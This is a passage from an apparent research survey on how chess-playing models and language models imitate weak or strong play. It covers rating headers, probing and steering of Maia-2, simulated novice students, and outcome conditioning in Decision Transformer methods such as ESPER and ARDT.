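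This model barely used the rating. The paper suggests that it learned one average style for all ratings because its training put too little emphasis on the differences between them. The scoring may also be too coarse, since even the best rating band scored only 10 points above random play. Either way, the result shows that a pure predictor doesn't automatically play worse when the header gives a low rating.

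Whether a header can change a model's strength also depends on which games the model learned from. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model that follows written descriptions of a player's style. Prompts for weak or strong play have no effect on its strength, because every player described in its training data is rated 2200 or higher. GPT-4 could have the same problem, because OpenAI's filter left no PGN games between weak players that would match a low-rated header.

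Any new header test should also keep the rest of the prompt the same, because changing its format could affect play enough to hide the effect of a rating. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) describes Dynomight's first test in November 2024, in which gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was the only model to do well against Stockfish on its lower settings. Dynomight later added three examples of valid moves and expected answers to the prompt, and Willison reports a huge improvement.

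### A live opponent who plays badly

None of these tests matches the situation a person would notice when playing against a language model, in which the person makes human mistakes and the model chooses its own moves from the start. In a random opening, both sides play terribly, and much more strangely than beginners do.

Acher did test gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct against a live opponent, in 61 games against a program that picked its moves at random. The model's output was illegal in 16 games, mostly because it didn't specify the new piece when promoting a pawn. It won 44 of the other 45 and drew one, taking about 14 moves on average. In the shortest game, the model, playing Black, gave checkmate on its second move after 1. g4 e5 2. f4.

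The model clearly played better than its opponent. But a player can blunder often and still beat random moves, so the score would not reveal a moderate decline. The header also named two of the world's best players, which should have kept the model's estimate of the players' skill high. Random moves may not suggest a game between beginners, because online games that contain them may well show a person or program easily beating a random mover. The model would then naturally predict good play from the other side.

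Karvonen's games from the normal start suggest that an ordinary weak opponent has a small effect on how well the models play. Stockfish's lowest level is much weaker than the average player in his training games. If its mistakes had sharply lowered the models' skill estimate, adding the skill vector should have helped a lot, but it added only about 23 Elo points for the larger model and 36 for the smaller. The gain would also be small, however, if the models were already playing as well as they could. Stockfish's mistakes also don't look much like a person's. As Frisoni and colleagues explain, its lower levels add random amounts to the scores of its best candidate moves.

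No published experiment appears to vary only the opponent's strength and measure the quality of a language model's moves. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) rated each move in games against random and weak opponents, but its standard set-up shows the model no earlier moves, so the model has no record from which to judge the opponent. Tang and colleagues changed the opponent's stated rating in Maia-2, but not the opponent's moves.

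Such an experiment would take fairly little compute. For the first 15 turns, a program that imitates a human rated 1500 could play the model's side, so that the earlier moves on that side are of similar quality in every game. The opponent would be a similar program, set to play like a person rated 1000 in half of the games and 1900 in the rest. The model would then take over, and an engine would score its next moves. Detecting a rise in the blunder rate from 4% to 5% would take roughly 7,000 moves from each half of the games.

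The two groups would be hard to compare because they would reach different positions. A weak opponent's mistakes leave the model's side further ahead, as the equation for the puzzles implies. In a position that is already won, even a poor move may hardly change the chance of winning, so the model could seem to play better against weak opponents when it was playing worse. To correct for this, the researchers could give the same positions to a player that sees only the board, such as Maia-2 at a fixed rating. If the language model's moves got worse relative to Maia-2's when the opponent was weak, the difference would have to come from the record.

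A second version of the experiment could test whether the opponent's blunders make the model play worse by lowering its skill estimate or by confusing it about where the pieces are. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a model that receives information about both players' skill followed by the moves of the game. Researchers could repeat the experiment while telling Allie that its own side is strong. This should remove most of the decline in the first case and make little difference in the second.

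## What a model playing at a weak level still represents

A model that leaves its bishop where a pawn can take it may have failed to detect the threat, or it may have detected the threat and predicted that the player would overlook it. In the second case, the model has the knowledge to play better but doesn't use it. Karvonen's steering results favour this explanation, but they don't show which facts his models still represented when they played badly.

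Copying weak players may require knowledge that those players lack. A beginner is more likely to lose a bishop when it is under attack, so detecting the attack helps a model predict the beginner's mistake. A model that also has to predict strong players needs to detect such attacks anyway.

### Models built to predict players of a given strength

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced the nine Maia models, which predict human chess moves at a chosen level. Each was trained on 12 million Lichess games between players from the same 100-point rating band, with bands running from the 1100s to the 1900s. Each model was most accurate for players in or near its own band, where it predicted 51% to 53% of their moves.

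Weakened engines did not imitate weak players in this way. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tested 15 versions of Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth. Every version predicted strong players' moves better than weak players', and the strongest versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every level. A shallow search gives the engine less information about later moves, but the resulting mistakes aren't typical of beginners.

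Because the nine Maia models learned from different games, the weaker ones may know less. Maia-2 is a better test because it is a single model whose parameters stay the same at every rating, so lowering the rating can't remove anything it learned in training. Its moves change mainly with the rating of the player to move, and the opponent's rating has little effect.

Tang and colleagues describe a puzzle with a checkmate in one move. The probability Maia-2 gave to the mating move rose from 0.22 at a rating of 1100 to 0.45 at 1900, and the mate became its first choice at 1500. The model could evidently still find the mate at 1100, although someone who saw only its first choice would think it couldn't. The older, separate models were less consistent. The one trained on 1100-rated players found the mate, while the one trained on 1700-rated players missed it.

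### Positions that only the low ratings get wrong

Jiao and colleagues tested whether Maia-2 lacks knowledge at low ratings or fails to use it. They ran the model on Lichess positions at all 11 rating settings and kept the 2.28 million where its first choice changed only from a worse move at low ratings to the engine's best move at high ones. They then narrowed these to the 1.15 million where the move at the lowest setting was a blunder.

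The model gets all of these positions wrong at the lowest setting and right at the highest because they were chosen that way. Tang and colleagues found the same kind of switch in about 22% of a different sample. If half of those also began with a blunder, the study would cover roughly one position in nine.

The selection makes sense for comparing weak and strong play, because the board and the model stay the same while the quality of the move changes. But it leaves out every position that Maia-2 can't solve at any rating, which is where knowledge is most likely to be missing. The study can therefore show that a low rating hides some of the model's knowledge, but not how much of its weak play is due to this.

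### Reading chess facts at each rating

Jiao and colleagues first checked whether Maia-2 still represents the relevant facts at low ratings. They defined 172 chess concepts that a program can check from the current board. 128 of them concern a threat on a particular square, such as whether the player has a piece there with more attackers than defenders. The others include pins, forks, open files and danger to the king. In 93.6% of the selected positions, the high-rated move dealt with at least one concept that the low-rated move did not.

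Each concept had a separate linear probe for each rating. Half of the examples contained the concept, so guessing would give 50%. The probes averaged about 96%, and for a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across ratings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest rating still scored about 93% on activations from the lowest, so the rating altered the representation a little but left most of it readable by the same probes.

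This is strong evidence that the model still represents these facts, but the design of Maia-2 made the result likely. A board encoder converts the position into features without receiving either player's rating. The ratings enter only in the two transformer blocks that follow, which combine information from different features. Each block adds its output to the existing activations instead of replacing them, so a fact the encoder has already computed remains readable unless the blocks cancel it.

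One result in the earlier paper by Tang and colleagues seems to point the other way. They probed Maia-2 for Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position and could read it more accurately at higher ratings. For simpler facts, such as whether the player can capture the opponent's queen, the rating made no difference.

The two sets of results are compatible. Capturing the queen is one of the 172 concepts in the later study, but Stockfish's overall evaluation is not. A low rating seems to preserve facts about individual pieces while making the overall evaluation harder to read. Tang and colleagues also found that the evaluation was easier to read before the ratings entered than afterwards. So the model may work out a good evaluation at every rating and then partly discard it for weak players. If so, it would be incomplete to say either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it has the knowledge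 but doesn't use it.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a newer model that would allow a harder test. Maia-3 attaches both players' ratings to every square of the board at the input. Nothing in its design keeps the early features independent of the rating, so constant probe accuracy would be more surprising there. Maia-3 also predicted human moves better than Maia-2 did, at 57.1% against 52.0%, although the test used blitz games and Maia-2 had learned from slower ones.

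Nobody appears to have compared what a model represents internally when playing at weak and strong levels. *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork?*, an exploratory online post, traces how Maia-3 arrives at knight forks that attack the king and queen together. The score of the forking move usually jumps in the sixth of the model's eight blocks. The author expects tactics to emerge earlier in the network at higher ratings, but tested only a rating of 2700. If this expectation is right, a model playing at a low rating might detect a fork too late in its computation to affect its move much.

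### Recovering the better move

A probe can't show that the model uses a fact or that the fact helps it find a good move, so Jiao and colleagues also tried to recover the better moves by retraining only the output layer. This layer converts 1,024 numbers into a score for each possible move and contains 8.2% of the model's parameters. They trained it to choose the best move, which Maia-2 already chose at its highest setting.

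Researchers trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions. On positions not used in training, the new layers chose the best move 82.8% of the time in the lowest rating band, up from 14.4%.

In a second experiment, they steered Maia-2 using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. For each concept, they found the features that best distinguished positions with the concept from those without it. They then strengthened up to 20 of those features by a factor of 2 to 20 while Maia-2 chose its move. This raised accuracy in the lowest band to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened randomly chosen features.

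| Rating setting | Original model | Random features strengthened | Relevant features strengthened | New output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The first row averages two settings, below 1100 and 1100–1199. The original model scores zero below 1100 because of how the researchers chose the positions, so it must already have found the best move about 29% of the time at 1100–1199. The measure also counts only the model's first choice. The best move may often have been a close second, in which case a small change in that move's score would turn a failure into a success.

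The new output layers were trained on the correct moves, so they may have learned to find those moves themselves instead of revealing what the model already represented. Jiao and colleagues partly address this in another experiment, where they trained the layers only on activations from the highest rating. These layers still found 80.0% of the best moves in the lowest band. Also, such a layer can only compute weighted sums of its inputs. It can't search ahead, so even at the low rating, the model must already have done most of the computation needed to find the move.

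A harder problem is that, for each concept, the researchers used only positions where the best move dealt with that concept and the low-rated move did not. Suppose the concept is an enemy piece on e5 with too few defenders. In every training and test position, it is correct to take the piece or otherwise act on the weakness. An output layer could therefore score well mostly by favouring captures on e5, without distinguishing good captures there from bad ones.

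When Jiao and colleagues applied each new layer to positions about other concepts, it did worse on average than the original layer at every band except the lowest. They fairly take this as evidence that the new layers had not become stronger players in general, but a layer that had simply learned to capture on e5 would show the same pattern. To test for this, they could add positions with the same threat where the best move is unrelated to it. They could also train an output layer directly on the board encoder's features, which the rating can't affect. If that layer did equally well, the recovered moves would show little more than that the low rating leaves information about the board intact.

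The objection about right answers applies less to the steering result, because the researchers used right answers only to choose how many features to strengthen and by how much. But steering also gives the model a hint, because the researchers strengthen the features for the threat that matters in that position. A chess coach gives a beginner a similar hint by pointing at a bishop that is under attack. If the beginner then saves it, they evidently knew what to do about an attacked bishop but had either not noticed the attack or not given it enough weight.

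On this reading, the steering supports the claim that Maia-2 contains knowledge it doesn't use, at least for simple threats. It also suggests that the model may resemble real beginners, most of whom know that an undefended piece can be taken but still leave pieces undefended. So we can't conclude that the model contains more knowledge than the players it copies just because it represents the threats they miss.

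The output layer never receives a rating, so whatever makes Maia-2 choose a beginner's move must happen in the two transformer blocks. Jiao and colleagues note that their retraining shows what can be recovered, but not where the original change takes place. A plausible explanation is that the low rating shifts the activations towards natural-looking moves, and the new output layer gives the threat enough weight to overcome that shift.

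### When the model has to infer the level

Maia-2 receives a definite rating, whereas a language model continuing a bare list of moves can rarely rule out that the players are strong. The language model should therefore give the good move more probability than it would if it were given a low rating.

Maia-2 receives the exact position every time, so it has that information even when the rating is low. A language model that tracks the board incorrectly after strange moves lacks the knowledge to play well. The Maia-2 results make it more plausible that a low skill estimate can weaken play on its own, but they can't show that a language model still represents the right facts after a strange game.

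Karvonen's small models would allow a closer test, because subtracting his skill vector makes them play worse after the same moves. Researchers could train probes for threats and pins on those models and compare the probes' accuracy with and without the vector subtracted. If the probes stayed accurate while play got worse, the Maia-2 result would extend to pure next-token predictors that infer skill from text. A fall in accuracy would be harder to interpret, since subtracting a large vector could damage the activations in other ways.

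### Language models told to act as novices

Teachers and test designers want language models to imitate students, for example to estimate how hard a new exam question is before real students try it. Most research on this uses chat and reasoning models, which often perform too well, the opposite problem from a chess model in a bad game.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested more than 20 models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on medical, reading and mathematics questions whose difficulty was known from real students' results. They told the models to act as students of low, average or high ability. The models had difficulty performing below their actual ability, and they often did well on questions that real students found hard.

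The instructions had some effect. The researchers also asked the models to estimate how hard each question was, and compared the resulting ranking with the real one. The average correlation was 0.28 without a role, where 1 would be a perfect match. Averaging each model's estimates across roles raised it to 0.35, although any single role could help or harm. The prompts deliberately included little description of a weak student, so the models had to rely on their own idea of one.

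More detailed prompts might not help. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) reports that models asked to reason step by step as novices were too coherent and too wordy, and that richer prompts made both problems worse. The models tended to smooth over the unresolved points and changes of direction found in real novices' reasoning.

There is also evidence that an instruction can lower performance. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 played students at five levels of ability. Its accuracy generally rose with the level on all three exams, one in science and two in English reading. This may be partly because GPT-3.5 is much weaker than current models. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reviews work on simulated examinees and notes that highly capable models had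 particular trouble holding back their knowledge.

A lower score doesn't make a model a realistic novice, because it may miss different questions than a novice would or correct itself too easily. *BEAGLE* (2026) measured how often a simulated student repeated the same type of error. Ordinary language models did so in only 7.8% of runs, while a system built to enforce novice behaviour did so in 86.2%. The paper takes the upper end of its realistic range, 92.0%, from a rule-based simulation rather than from real students, so the comparison shows that ordinary models correct their errors quickly but not that 86.2% is close to the human rate.

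These studies limit how far the chess results apply to assistants, because chat models don't reliably perform weakly even when the prompt clearly signals that they should or directly tells them to. A likely reason is that Maia-2 learned from millions of moves by weak players, labeled with their ratings, whereas developers train chat models to give correct answers. A short instruction to act like a novice has to counteract that training. But none of these studies tests this explanation by giving the same instruction to one model before and after its chat training.

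Training a model on mistakes works better than asking it for them. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) generated artificial examples of faulty reasoning, checking that each misconception was consistent with the wrong answer. Models trained on these examples more accurately produced the wrong answers that students with a particular misconception would give.

*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for a simulated algebra student. The model has to acquire one misconception while still solving the problems that the misconception doesn't affect, which rules out a model that makes more errors everywhere. But this standard only tests behaviour, so a model could meet it while still representing the correct method internally, much as Maia-2 represents threats that it doesn't respond to when playing at a low rating. Checking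 for this would require probes or a similar tool, along with a way to identify the correct method in the model's activations, which is much harder than identifying an attacked bishop.

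## Why asking for a win can assume a weak opponent

If a predictor plays badly when the record looks like a bad game, an obvious remedy is to make it look like a won one. PGN makes this easy, because the header gives the result before the moves. A language model trained on PGN files therefore has the final result in its context when it predicts each move, and it can learn how White's moves differ between games that White won and games that White lost. For outcome conditioning of this kind, with "1-0" in the header, Bayes' rule gives the ideal prediction:

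p(move | position, win) = p(move | position) × p(win | position, move) / p(win | position)

The predictor multiplies how often people play a move by how often that move went on to win, then divides the results by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1. This raises the probability of moves that won more often than average and lowers the probability of those that won less often.

The trouble comes from the win rate, because it depends on who was playing Black. Writing o for the type of opponent:

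p(win | position, move) = Σₒ p(o | position, move) × p(win | position, move, o)

A move's win rate is an average over the opponents who faced that move in the training games, so it doesn't depend on the opponent the model is about to play. It also averages over White's own later moves, which causes a separate error.

### A trap that works on most people

Suppose White can set a trap or play a sound move. In the training games, White set the trap 20% of the time and won 70% of those games. White played the sound move the other 80% of the time and won 50% of those. White therefore won 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 54% of all games, and used the trap in 0.14 / 0.54, or 25.9%, of those wins.

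Against a strong opponent, the trap wins 5% of the time and the sound move wins 45%. A model that copies the players would beat this opponent in 37.0% of games. If the header it was given recorded a win, it would set the trap more often and win 34.6%.

The header slightly raises the win rate against the opponents in the data, from 54.0% to 55.2%. For a single choice like this one, it can't lower that rate, because it always shifts probability towards the moves that beat those opponents more often.

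The effect also depends on the temperature. Near zero, the model in this example plays the sound move with or without the header, because that move is still more probable. But if players had set the trap 45% of the time, the header would raise the trap's share to 53.4%, and at near-zero temperature the model would switch from always playing the sound move to always setting the trap. Its win rate against the strong opponent would fall from 45% to 5%.

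A header that records a win for White is also evidence that Black is weak. If one opponent in ten is strong, and players set the trap equally often against everyone, then only 0.7% of the games in which White set the trap and won were against strong opponents. Given a "1-0" header and the trap, an ideal predictor would therefore assign a probability of about 99% to Black being weak.

If Black finds the right reply to White's gamble, the header still lists a White win. Few training games fit that record, and in most of them Black made another mistake later, so the model may keep gambling. Gambling is sensible for a player who is losing to a person, but it is a poor policy against an engine if White could still draw.

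Draws cause a further problem because a "1-0" header excludes them along with losses. Suppose a gamble wins 30% of the time and otherwise loses, while a quiet move wins 20% of the time and otherwise draws. The quiet move scores 0.60 points per game on average and the gamble only 0.30, but conditioning on a win favours the gamble by three to two.

### The Decision Transformer

Researchers have studied outcome conditioning mainly as a way to train agents from recorded behaviour. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) gave the method its standard form, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still bases its account of a family of methods on it.

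A Decision Transformer uses the same kind of network as the GPT models, but reads a record of states, actions and rewards. Before each state, the record gives the return-to-go, which is the sum of all rewards from that step to the end:

R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

The network learns to predict the action from the return-to-go, the state and the preceding steps. At test time, the user sets the first return-to-go to the total reward they want, and a program subtracts each reward as the agent earns it. In a board game where the only reward is 1 for winning, the return-to-go stays at 1 until the game ends, so it serves the same purpose as a result header.

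The method can produce behaviour better than the average in its data. Chen and colleagues trained a small model on random walks through a network of points, labelled by the number of steps left to a goal. When they asked for the highest possible return, the model produced shortest paths, although no one had demonstrated them. On the Atari game Breakout, where 100 is a professional player's score, their agent averaged 267.5, compared with 138.9 for the same network without the return-to-go. But on Qbert, asking for a high return gave no improvement. The agent scored 15.4 with the return-to-go and 17.3 without it.

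They also compared the agent with networks trained to imitate only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the data. In most of the robot-control tasks they tried, the agent did about as well as the best of these networks. Imitating only the best data is close to what Alexander's reader proposed for GPT-2, which was to train White's play only on games that White won. Selecting winners works well when good actions caused the wins, but less well when the winners were lucky, for example because they faced a weak opponent.

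### Luck and a careless opponent

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) pointed out in *You Can't Count on Luck* that the usual benchmarks hide this weakness. Chance plays almost no part in Atari games and simulated robot tasks, so repeating the actions that once earned a high score will usually earn it again.

A simple counterexample has three choices. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 or −6 with equal probability, for an average of −2.5. The third also loses on average, and it never pays exactly 1. The data comes from an agent that chose at random, so two-thirds of the cases that paid 1 came from the first choice and one-third from the second. A perfect predictor asked for a return of 1 will therefore pick the second choice a third of the time and earn −0.17 on average instead of 1. More data doesn't help, because the prediction is already correct.

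Paster and colleagues prove a general condition for when such requests work. Suppose that an agent predicts actions perfectly for a given goal. It will reach the goal every time if and only if knowing the goal would not change the prediction of what the environment does next:

p(next state | history) = p(next state | history, goal)

For a chess player, the environment includes the opponent, so the condition requires that White's victory carry no information about Black's replies. Games between people don't meet it, since Black's mistakes are a large part of why White wins.

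Their Connect Four experiment closely resembles the trap example. Players take turns dropping pieces into columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The opponent used a solver to play perfectly, except that when its best move was in the rightmost column, it failed to play there 20% of the time. The first player can always force a win with perfect play. A simpler strategy was to stack pieces in the rightmost column and hope that the opponent wouldn't block. Half of the training games came from a nearly perfect player and half from one that only stacked pieces on the right.

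The agent that was asked to win never became reliable. Paster and colleagues explain on the project's web page that it sometimes wrongly assumes the opponent will make a mistake.

The paper doesn't make clear how much this hurt the Decision Transformer's results, because it gives two figures for the model's best average score. Scores run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A table lists 0.8, which means 90% wins if there are no draws, but the text gives no more than 0.2, or 60% wins. The lower figure may belong to a simpler network, which scored 0.24 in a separate test.

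A rough calculation suggests that conditioning alone would produce the higher figure. If the careful player won every game and the stacking player one in five, the stacking player would supply one-sixth of the wins. An ideal predictor asked for a win would then start stacking in about one game in six and score about 0.73 overall. A score of 0.2 would suggest that the network had also learned the data poorly.

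To fix the problem, Paster and colleagues built ESPER, which labels each game with the average result of similarly played games instead of its own result. A network sorts the games into groups, and training penalises it if the group label helps a second network predict what the environment does next. This keeps the first network from grouping games by luck, but still lets it group them by how they were played. The final agent learns to predict actions from the group's average return. ESPER scored 0.99 in Connect Four.

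An average still depends on the opponents in the data. In the trap example, ESPER would ideally label the trap games 0.70 and the sound games 0.50. An agent asked for the highest label would set the trap every time and beat the strong opponent in only 5% of games, far less often than if it had conditioned on a win. ESPER worked in the Connect Four test because the agent faced the same opponent in training and testing.

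### When the opponent finds the best reply

*Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the new opponent is stronger than the ones in the data. It starts with a game in which the agent picks one of two actions and the opponent then replies. Either action can earn 6 if the opponent replies badly. Against the best reply, the first action earns 0 and the second earns 1, so a cautious agent should choose the second.

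Trained on games between two random players, a Decision Transformer asked for a return of 6 used both actions, since both had sometimes earned it. ESPER, an agent trained on average returns, preferred the first action because random opponents often replied badly to it, which raised its average.

Lowering the Decision Transformer's target return worked in this game, but it doesn't work in general. With a target near 1, the model found the safe action. But in a version of the gambling problem where an opponent controlled the payoffs, a target of 1 also failed, because the data included gambles that had returned 1.

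Their theorem states when the request is safe. It assumes that the game has no chance element, or at least that the goal carries no information about chance events. An agent that predicts perfectly for a goal will then reach it if the new opponent replies as opponents did *in the recorded games that reached that goal*. In chess, such an agent asked to win as White will win if Black plays as Black did in the games that White won. That opponent is weaker than the average one in the data. In the trap example, the opponents in the data lost to the trap 70% of the time, whereas the theorem requires an opponent who always loses to it. The theorem guarantees neither a win nor a loss against a better opponent.

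A method called ARDT addresses this by replacing each game's result with a worst-case return. For each of the agent's actions, a network estimates the outcome if the opponent makes the most damaging reply, the agent then makes its best move, and so on to the end of the game. Classical chess engines evaluate moves on the same principle. The estimate covers only moves that occur in the data, so if no recorded opponent ever refuted the trap, ARDT can't learn that it fails.

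The network learns these values by expectile regression, a form of curve fitting that can penalize overestimates and underestimates differently, depending on a setting called α. At 0.5, both kinds of error count equally and the estimate is an average, much like ESPER's. At 0.01, the value that Tang, Marques and colleagues used, overestimating the result after a reply is penalized 99 times as heavily as underestimating it by the same amount, which pushes the estimate close to the worst case. They then train an ordinary Decision Transformer on the new labels and ask it for a high return.

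In the Connect Four test, the agents learned from a mix of nearly random and nearly perfect play. An opponent listed as 70% optimal played the solver's best move 70% of the time and a random move otherwise. Scores again run from −1 to 1.

| Opponent | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% optimal | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50% optimal | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 70% optimal | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
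| 100% optimal | −1.00 | −0.98 | −1.00 |

ARDT and the Decision Transformer use the same kind of network and learn from the same games, but ARDT's lead grows from 0.37 against the weakest opponent to 0.59 against the 70% one. This fits the claim that the original labels made the Decision Transformer rely on its opponent's mistakes. Every agent does worse against better opponents, but that alone is weak evidence for the claim, because any imperfect player would.

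The bottom row limits the claim, because ARDT lost every game against the perfect opponent even though all the agents moved first and a perfect first player always wins. Worst-case labels are only as accurate as the network's estimates, and the data covered only part of the game.

Caution can also make an agent win less often. When the opponent played at random half of the time, lowering α improved ARDT's results at first and then made them worse. Tang, Marques and colleagues judged the agent with α = 0.01 too conservative, though it still did much better than the Decision Transformer.

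ARDT has another weakness in games with dice or other chance events. Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, give an example in which the agent has three actions, two of which always score 8. If the agent takes the third, the opponent's best reply leads to a position worth 5 with 90% probability and one worth 15 with 10% probability. That averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6, so the agent should choose one of the actions that score 8. ARDT can overrate the third action because it doesn't weight the 15 by its low probability. Their method, CART, averages over the chance outcomes of each reply before it picks the reply that is worst for the agent.

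CART had the best worst-case results across five small invented games, with training data that covered every possible course of play. The earlier paper found that ARDT could also cope with chance in one small game if α was chosen well, so it is unclear how much CART adds in larger games. Chess involves no chance, so the simpler method's assumption holds there.

### When the problem disappears

In the trap example, the result depends heavily on which opponent the method assumes. The rows for average and worst-case labels assume that ESPER and ARDT work ideally and that the data includes a game in which someone refuted the trap.

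| How the model chooses | Share of traps | Wins against opponents in the data | Wins against the strong opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the players | 20.0% | 54.0% | 37.0% |
| Conditions on a win | 25.9% | 55.2% | 34.6% |
| Seeks the best average label | 100% | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| Seeks the best worst-case label | 0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Conditions on a win and a strong opponent | 2.7% | 50.5% | 43.9% |

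The last row requires no new labels, because a user can specify both a White win and a rating of 2800 for Black in the same PGN header. When the model is conditioned on Black being strong, the relevant win rates are 5% and 45%, and also conditioning on a White win almost eliminates the trap.

Other chess models also receive the opponent's strength. In Maia-2, described by Jiao and colleagues, both players' ratings adjust the attention queries, which control which features of the position the network combines. Allie, the model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, represents a rating as a blend of two learned inputs, one for a 500-rated player and one for a 3000-rated player. A rating of 2000 is 40% of the first and 60% of the second. Because all ratings share these two inputs, the model can accept one that is rare in its data. But the opponent's rating helps only if the model uses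 it, and ChessGPT barely responded to ratings in its prompt.

Some combinations of ratings and result describe games that hardly exist. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1200 should score about 0.0001 per game against one rated 2800. If a header rates White at 1200 and Black at 2800 and gives White the win, the model has to extrapolate. Rating both players at 2800 avoids this.

More strong opponents in the training data can also remove the problem. Suppose again that players set the trap equally often against everyone, but the share of strong opponents rises from one in ten. The trap's win rate then falls faster than the sound move's. The two rates are equal when 40% of opponents are strong, and above that share, conditioning on a win makes the trap less likely.

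However, if players set the trap only against opponents they think are weak, its recorded win rate stays high no matter how many strong players are in the data, and a header without ratings would still favour it. Stating that the opponent is strong would fix this too, because the training games would not show people setting the trap against such players.

The 1800-rating filter that OpenAI used for GPT-4 must have removed the crudest traps, but players at that level still make plenty of mistakes. *CHSM8* describes 1.07 billion Lichess games chosen by the same rating limit, excluding games that ended because a player ran out of time or left. Only 6.2% were draws. Most experts believe, though nobody has proved, that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If they are right, the loser made at least one serious mistake in each of the other 93.8%.

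Asking for a win from a level position always assumes that the opponent will make a mistake, even in a game between grandmasters. This is harmless if the model plays for a mistake that its actual opponent might make, such as a slip in a difficult endgame, but harmful if it plays against an expert for a mistake that only a beginner would make.

### Has anyone shown this in a language model?

No published experiment appears to show that a "1-0" header makes a language model set more traps. The evidence above comes from much smaller networks trained on labelled returns, mostly in invented games and Connect Four. The formula applies to any ideal predictor whose training records state the result first, so a pure next-token predictor trained on full PGN files should show some effect, though its size is unknown. Karvonen's models can't show this effect because their training text had no headers.

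The best-known games also don't show whether asking for a win leads a model to play as if its opponent were weak. Carlini listed the result as a draw in his header, so a request for a win can't explain the unsound rook sacrifice against his colleague. Acher never varied the result in his headers, so his games can't show whether it affected play.

Some evidence suggests that headers matter in other ways. *The Chess Transformer* (2020), an early project that trained a GPT model on PGN files, proposed checking whether the higher-rated player wins more often in the games the model generates. That would test whether the model had linked the ratings to the moves and the result, but not whether a stated result changes the moves. *UniMaia* compared how often GPT-3.5, given one of two headers, predicted the move a person had played. A header with Elo ratings and the time control beat a grandmaster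 header by 0.9 to 1.2 percentage points in six comparisons. The difference is small, and the score measures how often the model matches human moves, not whether it prefers sound moves to traps.

Stating that White won could improve a language model's play for White. When the header gives no ratings, a White win suggests that White is the stronger player, so it raises the model's estimate of White's skill and lowers its estimate of Black's. The higher estimate for White could lead to better moves, which could hide an increase in traps caused by the lower estimate for Black. An experiment should therefore state both ratings and compare a draw with a White win, keeping the ratings and earlier moves the same.

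Engine scores alone wouldn't distinguish a trap from an ordinary mistake, because both can score badly. The same problem arises in *CHSM8* with a prompt to attack and sacrifice material, where a lower Elo rating can't separate faithful attacking play from bad play. Researchers could instead play out each move twice, once against an engine and once against a model of a 1200-rated human. Both kinds of move would do badly against the engine, but only the trap would do well against the human model.

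Chat assistants would need a separate test, since the formula for a pure predictor doesn't determine how they respond when someone tells them to win.

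## How a model's own moves mislead it

When a language model plays White, it predicts each move from a record that includes its own earlier moves. Nothing in a PGN file marks those moves as the model's own, so the model treats them like the moves in its training data, which people chose for their own reasons. It may then infer a cause for one of its moves that played no part in producing the move. A model prompted to win can also misjudge a plan, because its estimate reflects how well other players carried the plan out.

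### Treating one's own action as evidence

Douglas and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a stock trader. An expert knows, perhaps from private data, whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and buys or sells accordingly. A model learns from records of the expert's trades and profits, but not the private data. In these records the expert buys half the time, sells the other half, and always profits.

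When the model trades in the expert's place, it has no information about where the stock is going, so it buys with a probability of one half, and half of its purchases lose money. But once it has bought, it predicts a profit with certainty, because the expert in the records bought only when they knew the stock would rise. The model's own purchase is random, so it isn't evidence that the stock will rise.

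Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse this error, which they call an auto-suggestive delusion. Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what happens next. For someone watching an expert who knows θ, Bayes' rule gives:

p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) × p(a | θ) × p(o | θ, a)

An agent that chose the action without knowing θ should leave out the middle factor:

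p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) × p(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) means that the action came from outside and did not depend on θ. The agent can still learn from the results of its action, but not from having taken it.

Their example with a five-armed slot machine shows how much the extra factor can matter. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. Suppose a model copying this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss alone should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other arm, to a third of what they were. But the model also treats its own pull as evidence, and the expert would pull arm 3 six times as often if it were the best, so the odds double instead. A pull that pays multiplies them by 18. The model's estimate of the probability that an arm is the best therefore rises every time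 it pulls that arm, whatever the result.

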